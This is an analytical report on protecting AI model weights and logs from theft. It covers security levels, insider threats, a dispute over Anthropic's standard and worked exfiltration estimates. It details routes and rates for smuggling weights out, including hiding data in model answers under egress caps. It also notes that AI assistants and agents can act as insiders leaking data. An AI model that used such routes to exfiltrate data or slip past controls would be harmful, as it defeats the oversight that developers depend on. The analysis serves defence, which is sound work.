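**Separated networks** force an intruder to break in again at each boundary, which reduces A. If the inner network has no connection to the outside, the usable rate, r, is also zero for that route. The separation depends on the security of the machines that work on both sides of it, such as administrators' computers and backup systems.

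**Least privilege** means giving people only the access their work requires. RAND includes a coarse form at SL1, with a few broad roles such as engineering, so every engineer might still be able to read the same files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a stricter version, just-in-time access, which grants access to a system for a particular task and removes it afterwards. If an engineer needs the checkpoints for four hours a week, an intruder who takes over the account at a random moment has about a 2 per cent chance of having access to them immediately, but one who can wait a week will probably get it anyway.

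**Approval by two people** makes it harder for an intruder with one stolen account to add the weights to A. Anthropic requires it for access to weights, and RAND recommends approval by several people from SL3 upwards. How much it helps depends on how many people can approve requests. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing their account to an intruder. With 200 approvers, there is a 60 per cent chance that intruders get at least two accounts in a year, which is enough to approve their own request. With 20 approvers, the chance is about 2 per cent. These figures assume that each account is broken into separately, so they don't cover an intruder who controls the login system and can impersonate everyone.

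RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

**Hardware keys** are small devices that people must have with them to log in. RAND recommends them at SL2, with a fresh confirmation for every sensitive action or after about a minute without one. They would have blocked logins like those in the 2024 Snowflake thefts, where a password was enough. They make it harder to take over an account but do not reduce what the account can read, and they do little against stolen access tokens like those taken from Drift, because software uses tokens without a person present.

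**Approved-software lists** stop a computer from running programs that the AI developer has not approved. Anthropic uses them on staff devices. They make it harder for an intruder to enlarge A by spreading to other machines, and they may lower r by blocking copying tools. An intruder can still misuse approved programs, and researchers who write and run new code need exceptions.

**Encryption in storage** removes stolen drives and backups from A if the thief doesn't have the key. It doesn't protect against a stolen account that has permission to decrypt the files. Starting at SL2, RAND recommends keeping the keys in a dedicated system that requires a login.

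**Encryption in use**, or confidential computing, relies on processors that keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside protected hardware. This can prevent a server's administrators and a cloud provider's staff from accessing the weights. RAND places it at SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In 2025 academic researchers defeated several versions, but they needed physical access to the machines.

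**Limits on portable storage** close one route for taking data out, so they reduce r rather than A. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend banning external drives starting at the third of their five levels.

**Shorter retention** reduces A proportionally. Cutting retention from a year to 30 days removes 92 per cent of the stored conversations. But the developer can't always choose how long to keep data. For several months in 2025, a US court required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. Shorter retention also doesn't suit security logs, because investigators need old ones to trace slow thefts.

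### What RAND recommends at SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but its recommendations only cover them from SL3 upward. The table lists some of the measures, and each level also includes those of the levels below it.

| Level | Where the weights are | How people reach them | Staff and testing | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated devices | Through software that makes copying harder | Insider-threat programme; testers who play the part of insiders | 2 |
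| SL4 | Isolated storage with a hardware limit on output; encryption in use where available | Through specialised hardware; no personal devices nearby | Occasional integrity tests of employees; trial thefts of the weights | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for models in production | Under supervision, for everyone | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret material | 8 |

Of the changes at SL3, the restricted software interface reduces A the most. Most staff who use a model need only to get its answers or run experiments on it, and an interface can let them do this without giving them a copy of the weights. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software to enforce the most important limits and moves them into hardware. The SL5 rules aim to stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

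Extra layers of security help most if they fail independently. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in 100 and four would let through one in 10,000. Layers that share an administrator or a login system would let through many more.

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A developer that has completed the SL4 list can therefore be less sure that its measures are sufficient than one that has completed the SL2 list.

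### What developers say they meet

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. The difference matters because a developer below SL3 may also be vulnerable to major criminal groups and its own staff.

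Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. RAND could therefore have missed weaknesses as well as controls that Anthropic does not publicise.

Anthropic's own statements support the same conclusion as the reviews. Faisal reports that in August 2026 the company said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It described sophisticated insiders, and states that combine previously unknown software flaws in new ways, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer met the higher standard. An estimate for a state attacker should therefore include the weights in A, unless the developer has evidence of stronger protection.

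The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened internal access that year by restricting which employees could see sensitive projects, a practice the company called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for the project. The company also kept some proprietary technology on offline computers, used fingerprint checks at some doors, and blocked unapproved outside internet connections. The restrictions on staff and the offline computers reduce A, while the blocked connections reduce r. The article did not include the number of people who could still read the weights.

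Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's security levels as targets. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These targets do not describe the company's current defences.

### When the thief already has access

An insider does not have to break in, and their file access can look like ordinary work. They may also avoid the network by physically carrying data out. The table compares how well each control works against three kinds of thief. It assumes the cloud worker can handle the servers but has no account with the developer.

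| Control | Outsider with a stolen password | Employee with authorised access | Cloud worker with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Strong | None | None |
| Least privilege | Limits A to what the account can read | Limits A to what the job requires | Little |
| Approval by two people | Strong | Strong, unless two people collude | Little |
| Encryption in storage | None if the account can decrypt | None if the job requires decryption | Strong for stolen drives |
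| Encryption in use | Mainly against administrators' accounts | Mainly against administrators | Potentially strong |
| Ban on portable storage | Not relevant | Strong if the computer enforces it | Little |
| Egress cap | Strong for large files | Strong over the network only | None for drives carried out |

The controls that still work against employees are those that limit what one person can do alone. A restricted interface is especially useful because it lets researchers use the weights but not copy them. Monitoring can also help, but theft is harder to spot among an insider's normal activity. A researcher who opens 50 GB of files every day could copy a different 50 GB each day for a year, 18 TB in total, without reading more than usual.

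Just-in-time access is also weaker against insiders, because A grows with each new task. An employee given access to a different 100 GB each week never has access to more than 100 GB at once but can collect 5.2 TB in a year. The estimate for a long-serving employee should therefore include all the data the job is likely to give them access to over time.

Compartments limit this total by dividing sensitive work into separate areas and giving most people access to only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend enforcing the boundaries with encryption from their fourth level up, so that even an employee planted by a foreign state would reach only one compartment. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This restriction would seriously hinder AI research, where progress often depends on combining ideas from several teams.

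AI systems can also act as insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could show employees material from compartments they aren't authorized to enter. A for any employee who can question the assistant then includes everything the assistant can read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the controls meant to block harmful actions by the company's own models. An AI agent that does an engineer's work needs many of the engineer's permissions, so developers should apply least privilege to it too.

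### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. The company first applied the policy's third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That level's security standard committed the company to strong protection against most attempts to steal model weights, including those by criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

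About a week before the release, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had continuing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, the standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to take the weights.

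In November 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its commitment. The standard promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those at cloud providers. Anthropic runs Claude in many ordinary data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The critic argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's support, could get almost unlimited physical access to servers that hold the weights. According to the critic, a competent team could then extract the weights because current data centres lacked many of the protections that Anthropic had described in its work on confidential computing.

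The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk in the next year. The critic's complaint was that Anthropic could not provide the protection it promised in the policy.

A senior security executive at Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company ran its models, including the cloud, without exception. The executive would not discuss particular partners. Another employee at first said the May change had put this threat out of scope, and doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

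The argument then depended on who counted as an insider. The critic thought that a definition covering everyone with access to the machines would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that most readers of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. The staff member said the exclusion was meant for people authorised to access the weights, so cloud workers who could touch the machines without that authorisation were still in scope. The staff member did not know all the details but had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against these workers.

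That clarification strengthened Anthropic's commitment. The company has kept it if cloud workers are out of scope, but then it doesn't cover an important group. If they are in scope, Anthropic needs to show that its partners' servers can withstand an attack by someone with physical access, and it has published no such evidence.

Another participant defended the cloud companies by pointing to Amazon's Nitro servers, which give Amazon's staff no way to log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. This is good evidence that the design protects against a dishonest administrator working alone, but weaker evidence that it protects against the critic's main concern, a team that can open the hardware and has an executive's backing.

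The staff member promised to push for clearer wording. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The August risk report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope. The policy changes it lists concern the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and also reporting dates, redactions and governance.

The number of people with physical access matters more to a volume estimate than the exact wording. A cloud worker who got the weights out of one server's memory could carry out a complete model, bypassing any egress cap. A developer that uses several cloud providers should estimate this route separately for each.

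### Why weights are easier to lock down than logs and ideas

Most staff only need to run the model, not read its weights, but they do have to read logs, code and research notes. An engineer fixing a fault may need to read the conversation in which it occurred, and programmers often work with a full copy of the code.

Six of the 44 attack vectors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed are specific to research ideas. These include drawing ideas out of employees in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, and learning ideas from former staff. The experts they consulted thought the most serious threat was attackers recruiting, deceiving or pressuring people.

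Their five insight security levels show how much a developer would have to change to protect ideas as well as weights:

| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments; no external drives or personal devices; controls on copying text and capturing screens |
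| 4 | Isolated networks; two people present for the most sensitive work; no AI coding assistants run by outside companies |
| 5 | No remote work; travel restrictions; on-site living quarters |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third begins to slow people down, and the top two would change how a company operates. The experts broadly agreed that strong protection was costly but disagreed about whether it was worth it. Those from traditional cybersecurity were more doubtful about measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, which most of those from the intelligence services considered essential against states.

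Because of these costs, a developer is likely to protect its weights better than its other data. An intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account would therefore probably find mainly logs, datasets, code and documents. Logs could make up most of this data by volume.

Weights are most exposed where researchers need more than the model's answers. RAND treats research as a separate environment from public services because researchers retrain models and examine how they work. Each experiment can leave behind another version of the weights or a full checkpoint. If 50 researchers each keep two 6 TB copies of a three-trillion-parameter model, research storage holds 600 TB of weights besides the original. A developer that guards only the official copy will underestimate A by that amount.

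Developers can give logs some of the same protection by letting staff query the whole store without being able to download it. An analyst measuring how often a model makes a particular mistake may need only a count and a sample of conversations. A sample of 10,000 conversations at 20 KB each takes up 200 MB, compared with 150 TB for the imaginary developer's 30 days of logs. Someone who stole the analyst's account could repeat the request, so the system would also have to limit how many conversations each account can retrieve in a day.

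## Worked estimates for four cases

Each of the four cases below puts low, central and high inputs into the formula, which takes the loss as the smaller of A and r × t. The inputs are illustrative because public evidence gives only rough ranges, and no AI developer has published measured values for its own network. All the estimates assume that the intruder is already inside the network and copying data, so they cover the size of a theft, not its likelihood.

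| Case | Low | Central | High | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group copying logs from cloud storage | 1.4 TB | 32 TB | 150 TB | Time to cut-off |
| State intruder in a monitored research network with no cap | 2.6 TB | 21 TB | 150 TB | Daily chance of detection |
| State intruder in a capped inference cluster | 0.003 TB | 0.9 TB | 30 TB | Usable share of the cap |
| Insider with a portable drive | 2 TB | 4 TB | 80 TB | Number of trips |

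The low figure combines the inputs that favour the defender, and the high figure combines those that favour the thief. The last column shows which input changes the result most when each is moved from low to high with the others at their central values.

### A criminal group copying logs from the cloud

A thief with a stolen cloud credential might copy at 1 to 10 Gbit/s for 12 to 72 hours, which gives 5.4 to 324 TB. A central guess of 2 Gbit/s for 36 hours gives 32.4 TB.

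The table uses three hours instead of twelve for the low case, because Sophos' investigators found a median of 2.7 hours between theft and detection in 2024. The amount stolen is also capped, because the thief can take only the logs that the credential gives access to. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of access controls stores 5 TB of logs a day and keeps them for 30 days, or 150 TB in all. A narrow account might have access to 5 per cent of that (7.5 TB), and a broader one to ten days' worth (50 TB).

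| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable rate (r) | 1 Gbit/s | 2 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
| Time to cut-off (t) | 3 hours | 36 hours | 72 hours |
| Reachable logs (A) | 7.5 TB | 50 TB | 150 TB |
| r × t | 1.35 TB | 32.4 TB | 324 TB |
| Loss | 1.35 TB | 32.4 TB | 150 TB |

The loss ranges from 2.7 to 50 TB if only the time changes, from 7.5 to 32 TB if only the reachable logs change, and from 16 to 50 TB if only the rate changes. A developer that kept logs for a year would lose the full 324 TB in the high case, but still 32 TB in the central case.

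The estimate leaves out intrusions that end before any copying starts. In the 2024 cases that Sophos investigated, the median gap between the start of an attack and the theft was about 73 hours. In an attack with that gap, a team that finds the intruder within three days loses no logs.

### A state intruder in a research network without a cap

A patient intruder who copies at 100 Mbit/s takes 1.08 TB a day, or 97 TB in 90 days if nobody notices. To allow for detection, suppose the developer has the same chance, p, of finding the intruder each day. Counting the day of discovery as a full day of copying, the average number of days is:

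(1 − (1 − p)^90) ÷ p

| Daily chance of detection | Average loss | Chance of losing at least 1.5 TB | Chance of losing at least 50 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93 TB | over 99% | 95% |
| 0.57% | 76 TB | 99% | 77% |
| 5% | 21 TB | 93% | 9% |
| 21% | 5 TB | 72% | practically zero |

The 0.57 per cent row corresponds to the median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases. A monitored research network should detect someone sending out an extra terabyte every day sooner than that, so the central estimate uses a 5 per cent daily chance of detection. The low case combines 50 Mbit/s with a 21 per cent chance, and the high case combines 200 Mbit/s with 0.57 per cent.

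Detection matters more than speed here, and possibly much more than the table suggests. If the daily chance of detection rises in proportion to the copying rate, at 5 per cent for every terabyte a day, the average loss is about 20 TB whether the thief copies quickly or slowly, provided the thief doesn't stop first.

A smaller theft may still include the most valuable file. A three-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes up 1.5 TB, and an intruder who starts with it can copy it in less than a day and a half. Raising the daily chance of detection from 0.57 to 5 per cent protects most of the checkpoints and cuts the average loss by more than two-thirds, but it only lowers the intruder's chance of getting the model from 99 to 93 per cent.

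### A state intruder in a capped inference cluster

Suppose a cap lets 1 TB a day out of an inference cluster, and an intruder can use 1 per cent of it, or 10 GB a day, by hiding data in answers to customers. Stealing the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take 200 days, or 50 days after fourfold compression. The next table adds a three-trillion-parameter model and the intruder's chance of finishing undetected.

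| File | Days needed | Success if p is 0.1% a day | If p is 0.57% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits (0.5 TB) | 50 | 95% | 75% | 8% |
| 3 trillion parameters, 4 bits (1.5 TB) | 150 | 86% | 42% | under 0.1% |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits (2 TB) | 200 | 82% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 3 trillion parameters, 16 bits (6 TB) | 600 | 55% | 3% | practically zero |

The usable share of output is the least certain input. Brown and colleagues' limits on fake accounts and hidden data come to 0.02 per cent of all output, while a thief who could send data outside the answers might use a spare margin of 10 per cent. Over 90 days, the loss would be 0.018 TB at the lower share and 9 TB at the higher, a 500-fold difference. Extending the theft from 14 days to a year increases the loss only 26-fold.

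The full range runs from 2.8 GB to 30 TB. The low case combines the smallest share with 14 days. The high case combines the largest share with a year, which would give 36.5 TB, but the hypothetical developer has only 30 TB of finished weights to steal.

The central estimate is a loss of 0.9 TB, three-fifths of the 1.5 TB file. Part of a weights file does not make a working model, so the thief has probably failed, even though the volume is large compared with most known thefts from AI companies.

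The cap alone sets a much looser limit. At 1 TB a day, it allows 90 TB in 90 days, and an intruder who could use all of it could copy the 1.5 TB model in a day and a half. In this case, the checks that confine the intruder to 1 per cent of the traffic provide most of the protection.

A developer can reduce that dependence by lowering the cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing outputs before they cross the boundary, for example by removing the model's reasoning text or sending only combined results. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the output, removing it would allow a cap of 100 GB a day. Stealing the 1.5 TB model would take more than four years at a 1 per cent share, and an intruder who defeated every check would still need 15 days.

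### An insider with a portable drive

An employee who fills a 4 TB drive at 500 MB a second needs 8,000 seconds, or just over two hours. If the workstation reads from the file store through a 1 Gbit/s port, the same copy takes almost nine hours.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive capacity | 2 TB | 4 TB | 8 TB |
| Copying speed | 125 MB/s | 500 MB/s | 1 GB/s |
| Copying time per trip | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
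| Trips | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Loss | 2 TB | 4 TB | 80 TB |

The number of trips matters most, since ten trips with the central estimate's 4 TB drive would take out 40 TB. Copying speed barely affects the loss, because even the slowest speed in the table leaves enough time to fill the drive.

The ranges obscure how much the loss depends on whether the computer allows writing to a drive. The loss by this route is zero if the developer blocks such writing on every machine that can read the weights, but it can be a complete model by the end of the afternoon if the developer has overlooked one. It is more useful to report the chance of an overlooked machine and the size of the resulting loss separately, because an average, such as 0.4 TB for a one-in-ten chance, describes neither outcome.

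### From ranges to a curve

A high estimate built from several high inputs is less likely than any one of them, which a row of low, central and high figures does not show. If the rate and the time are independent and each have a one-in-20 chance of exceeding their high values, both will exceed them in about one in 400 thefts.

Risk analysts usually deal with the problem by drawing a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance that a loss is at least a certain size. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on cyber risk, builds such a curve in money by drawing random losses many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The same method works for terabytes:

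1. Choose a range for each input and decide which values within it are more likely.
2. Draw one random value for each input.
3. Calculate the loss, the smaller of A and r × t.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. For each volume X, count the share of results that are at least X.

One draw for the cloud theft might be a transfer rate of 1.3 Gbit/s for 60 hours, with 22 TB of reachable logs. The line could carry 35 TB in that time, but only 22 TB is reachable, so the loss is 22 TB. If 400 of the 10,000 results are 100 TB or more, the chance of losing at least 100 TB is 4 per cent.

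A log-normal distribution suits quantities that could plausibly be several times larger or smaller than the estimate, because it makes doubling as likely as halving. For the cloud theft, suppose the median rate is 2 Gbit/s, with a 90 per cent chance of a value between 0.5 and 8. The median time is 36 hours, with a range of 9 to 144, and the median for the reachable logs is 50 TB, with a range of 10 to 250. These ranges are symmetrical around the medians on a logarithmic scale, so they differ somewhat from the ones in the case above.

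With these inputs an exact calculation is possible, and a simulation with 10,000 draws should come within about one percentage point of it.

| Volume stolen | Inputs vary independently | Fast copying tends to end sooner | Attacker's skill sets all three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 TB | 98% | over 99% | 92% |
| At least 10 TB | 80% | 87% | 76% |
| At least 30 TB | 37% | 38% | 52% |
| At least 100 TB | 4% | 2% | 24% |
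| At least 300 TB | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |

When the inputs are drawn independently, the median theft is about 22 TB. This is less than the central estimate of 32 TB because in many draws the thief has copied all the logs before the time is up. Multiplying the top of the range for the rate by the top of the range for the time gives 518 TB, but r × t reaches that volume in only about 1 per cent of draws, even before A limits it.

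The average can also be higher than the central estimate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a range, then fit a curve to them. For quantities such as costs they use a PERT distribution, whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Rates of 1, 2 and 10 Gbit/s give an average of 3.2 Gbit/s, and times of 3, 36 and 72 hours give 36.5 hours. The average of r × t is then about 52 TB, compared with the central estimate of 32 TB, because a few very fast thefts raise it. A developer would need the central estimate to budget for typical incidents, but the average to budget for total losses over many years.

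Brown and colleagues list the lack of probability distributions as a limit of their model of weight theft. They tried ranges for some inputs, so their results are "what if" calculations. For example, they give the chance of success for a particular number of fake accounts without estimating how likely a thief is to have that many.

The curve also applies only if a theft takes place. If a developer thought it had a 2 per cent chance a year of a cloud theft like this one, the chance of losing at least 100 TB would be 4 per cent of 2 per cent, or one in 1,250 a year. The 2 per cent would be much harder to justify than anything else in the calculation.

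### Inputs that move together

The last two columns of the table keep the same ranges for rate, time and reachable logs, and change only how the inputs relate to one another. The chance of losing at least 100 TB ranges from 2 to 24 per cent.

When monitoring works, faster copying tends to be discovered sooner. The third column represents this with a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the rate and the time, which makes both very large and very small thefts less common. A simulation can model this more directly by drawing the rate first, calculating the daily chance of detection from it, and then drawing the day of discovery. That approach suits the research network, where the main uncertainty is how the alarms respond to speed.

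Skill has the opposite effect, because an attacker capable of reaching a fast connection is probably also better at staying unnoticed and opening more of the storage. In the last column, skill completely determines all three inputs, and the chance of losing at least 100 TB is six times as high as with independent inputs. Real attackers fall between these two extremes, so the calculation should draw the attacker's skill first and then draw the other inputs from ranges that depend on it.

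Murray and colleagues recommend treating shared causes this way. Where the cause is unknown, they suggest copulas, mathematical functions that link separate distributions without changing any of them, though they left copulas out of their own cyber example for simplicity. They also draw all the inputs in each round from the same expert. Mixing a pessimistic expert's rate with an optimistic expert's detection time would produce a combination that neither believes.

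*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that estimates can understate the largest losses if they assume independence, which is tempting because it needs no further evidence, or if they use distributions that make extreme values too rare. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* acknowledges that its log-normal curves understate the most extreme financial losses from cyber incidents for this second reason.

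Financial losses can exceed anyone's expectations, but a thief can't copy more data than A or send more than the line can carry. A log-normal curve has no upper limit, so a simulation should discard draws above what the equipment can carry. A wrong value for A is a greater danger. If a developer forgets about a backup holding 500 TB of checkpoints, the simulation will understate how much could be stolen, however carefully the developer chooses the distributions.

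### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how advanced AI might develop, describes a theft in enough detail to check. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 from OpenBrain, an invented American company with security at RAND's SL3 level. They use an insider's administrator access to copy a 2.5 TB file from 25 servers at once. Each server sends a 100 GB piece out in less than five minutes, and the whole operation takes under two hours. The data centre's outgoing connection can carry about 100 GB a second.

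The transfer figures are consistent. Sending 100 GB in five minutes requires a third of a gigabyte per second, and 25 servers sending at that speed would use about 8 per cent of the connection's capacity. The connection could carry 720 TB in two hours, so the amount stolen is limited by the size of the file and hardly at all by the transfer rate.

The 2.5 TB file size is a mistake. The scenario gives the model 5 trillion "half-precision" parameters, which would take up 10 TB at 16 bits each. A 2.5 TB file would hold them at 4 bits each. At the same speed, stealing 10 TB would take each server 20 minutes instead of five, and the theft would still fit into two hours.

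The assumed speed is less plausible. Together, the servers send data at a rate of 720 TB a day, about seven times the top of the planning range for a research network and 600 times the rate in the Colonial Pipeline theft. A site that moves weights between data centres could have such a connection. But the scenario also requires the company to let the servers that hold its most valuable file use that connection to reach outside destinations, and it requires live monitoring to fail. The company's AI traffic monitor detects an anomalous transfer only after the weights have been stolen.

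Rinberg and colleagues divide weight thefts into three kinds. Fast thefts finish before people can intervene, intermediate ones last days or weeks, and slow ones last months or years, by which time the model may be out of date. The Agent-2 theft is fast, like the insider's copy to a drive. Even an automatic cut-off that took 20 minutes would come too late. A cap of 1 TB a day would stretch the same theft to two and a half days and give people time to respond.

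After the theft, OpenBrain similarly closes most of its fast outside connections, though its training sites still have to exchange weights. In the scenario, stealing the next model, which is about 10 TB, would then take more than three months. Ten terabytes in 90 days is 111 GB a day, about 11 times what the intruder in the capped inference cluster could take.

One early reader of the scenario has since become less optimistic about such limits. Developers may get more of a model's ability from later training and less from its size, which would make the files smaller. Thieves might also distil the results of that training into a smaller model before sending it out. In either case, a thief would need to move less data, so a fixed cap would provide less protection.

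### How long the weights should hold out

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, counts a developer as meeting a given level of weight security if it has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Dean also reports an anonymous poll at AI security workshops, in which most security professionals expected a state to steal a leading US model before 2030. The poll is modest evidence, because people who attend such workshops may be more worried than their colleagues.

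Greenblatt, who proposed upload limits in 2024, has set a longer target, of two years, for when AI makes AI research ten times faster. Over those two years, a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights, meaning one of the three most important cyber operations of the year, should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing.

The two standards are easier to compare over the same period. If each two-month period carried a separate 5 per cent chance of theft, a developer would have a 54 per cent chance (0.95^12) of avoiding theft for two years. Reaching 80 to 90 per cent requires a chance of theft of only about 0.9 to 1.8 per cent every two months, roughly a sixth to a third of what Dean allows. The comparison is crude because it treats the periods as independent, when an attacker can learn from a failed attempt.

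A cap alone could meet Greenblatt's target for theft over the network if it kept the intruder to less than about 2 GB a day, so that the 1.5 TB model took more than two years to steal. In the worked case, the intruder can take 10 GB a day from the capped inference cluster, five times that limit. This is 1 per cent of the cluster's 1 TB daily cap. To meet the target, the lab would have to cut the intruder's usable share to 0.2 per cent or lower the cap to 200 GB a day.

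The target, however, applies to all routes combined. If a state could try four independent routes, the defences on each would need a 95 to 97 per cent chance of holding for two years. An insider with a drive needs about two hours to steal the data, and limiting network traffic cannot slow that route.

A critic with experience of high-security work replied that no such protection exists for a file in daily use. The critic argued that RAND's measures would not provide it and do not address several standard espionage techniques. Companies would also never adopt the strictest measures, in the critic's view, because isolating the network and controlling the whole supply chain would practically shut the business down. The critic had often seen clients ask for very high assurance, reject the only means of achieving it and then call a much weaker substitute equivalent. The critic preferred to prepare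 for what happens after a theft, but doubted that companies would do this either, since they would have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

Part of this objection has since weakened. Thiergart and colleagues work with security engineers from leading developers and aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and RAND now thinks developers could build an SL5 site that runs only finished models. Both therefore consider the strict measures worth planning for. But nobody has published evidence that these measures would succeed 80 per cent of the time against a top state operation. The volume calculation supports the target for one route, a physically capped connection with a very low limit. For insiders and physical access, the critic's scepticism is better supported than the target.

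### Common errors

Mistakes in these estimates often leave a recognisable sign.

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for bytes | Treating 2 Gbit/s as 2 GB a second turns the central cloud theft from 32 TB into 259 TB | The result is wrong by a factor of exactly eight |
| Wrong number of zeros | Dean compares 1 KB with 2 TB a month and calls the difference about a million; it is two billion | Dividing one figure by the other does not give the stated ratio |
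| Wrong precision for the weights | *AI 2027* gives 2.5 TB for 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits | The file size divided by the parameter count is not two bytes |
| Link speed for usable rate | Assuming 108 TB a day from an office with a 10 Gbit/s line | The estimate leaves no capacity for anyone else's traffic |
| Dwell time for copying time | Multiplying a 122-day dwell time by a full day's copying | Copying starts in the first minute after entry |
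| A thief's claim for a measurement | Treating 10 PB from Tianjin as a known loss | The figure is round, and every account of it leads back to the seller |
| Silence for safety | Concluding that nobody has stolen any weights because no theft is public | The claim does not mention what records anyone checked |

Unit errors are the easiest to catch, because recalculating one line of the estimate reveals them. Using a link's rated speed instead of its usable rate is harder to spot, because the rated speed is a real figure from a contract or product label. One way to catch this mistake is to check what else the estimate implies. For example, a theft that filled a 10 Gbit/s office line for a day would leave staff without a working internet connection, and someone would complain within hours.

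The best way to check a thief's claim is to compare the amount of data outsiders have examined with the amount the thief says exists. At Tianjin, outsiders had examined a few gigabytes of a claimed 10 PB. An analyst can still use a claimed volume as an upper value if they label its source and don't base the central figure on it.

For an AI developer, the most consequential error is to treat a lack of public reports as a lack of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The theft of NovelAI's image model suggests that this finding is too strong for small companies, but it is a fair description of the leading developers. How reassuring it is depends on how often such a theft would become public.

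Suppose someone puts the chance that a state has already stolen a leading model at 10 per cent, and thinks one in five such thefts would be public by now. The absence of any public report should lower their estimate only to about 8 per cent. If four in five thefts would be public, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. The same calculation applies to a developer's own records. A search that finds nothing is good evidence against a theft if the logs cover every route for two years, but very weak evidence if they cover one route for 90 days.
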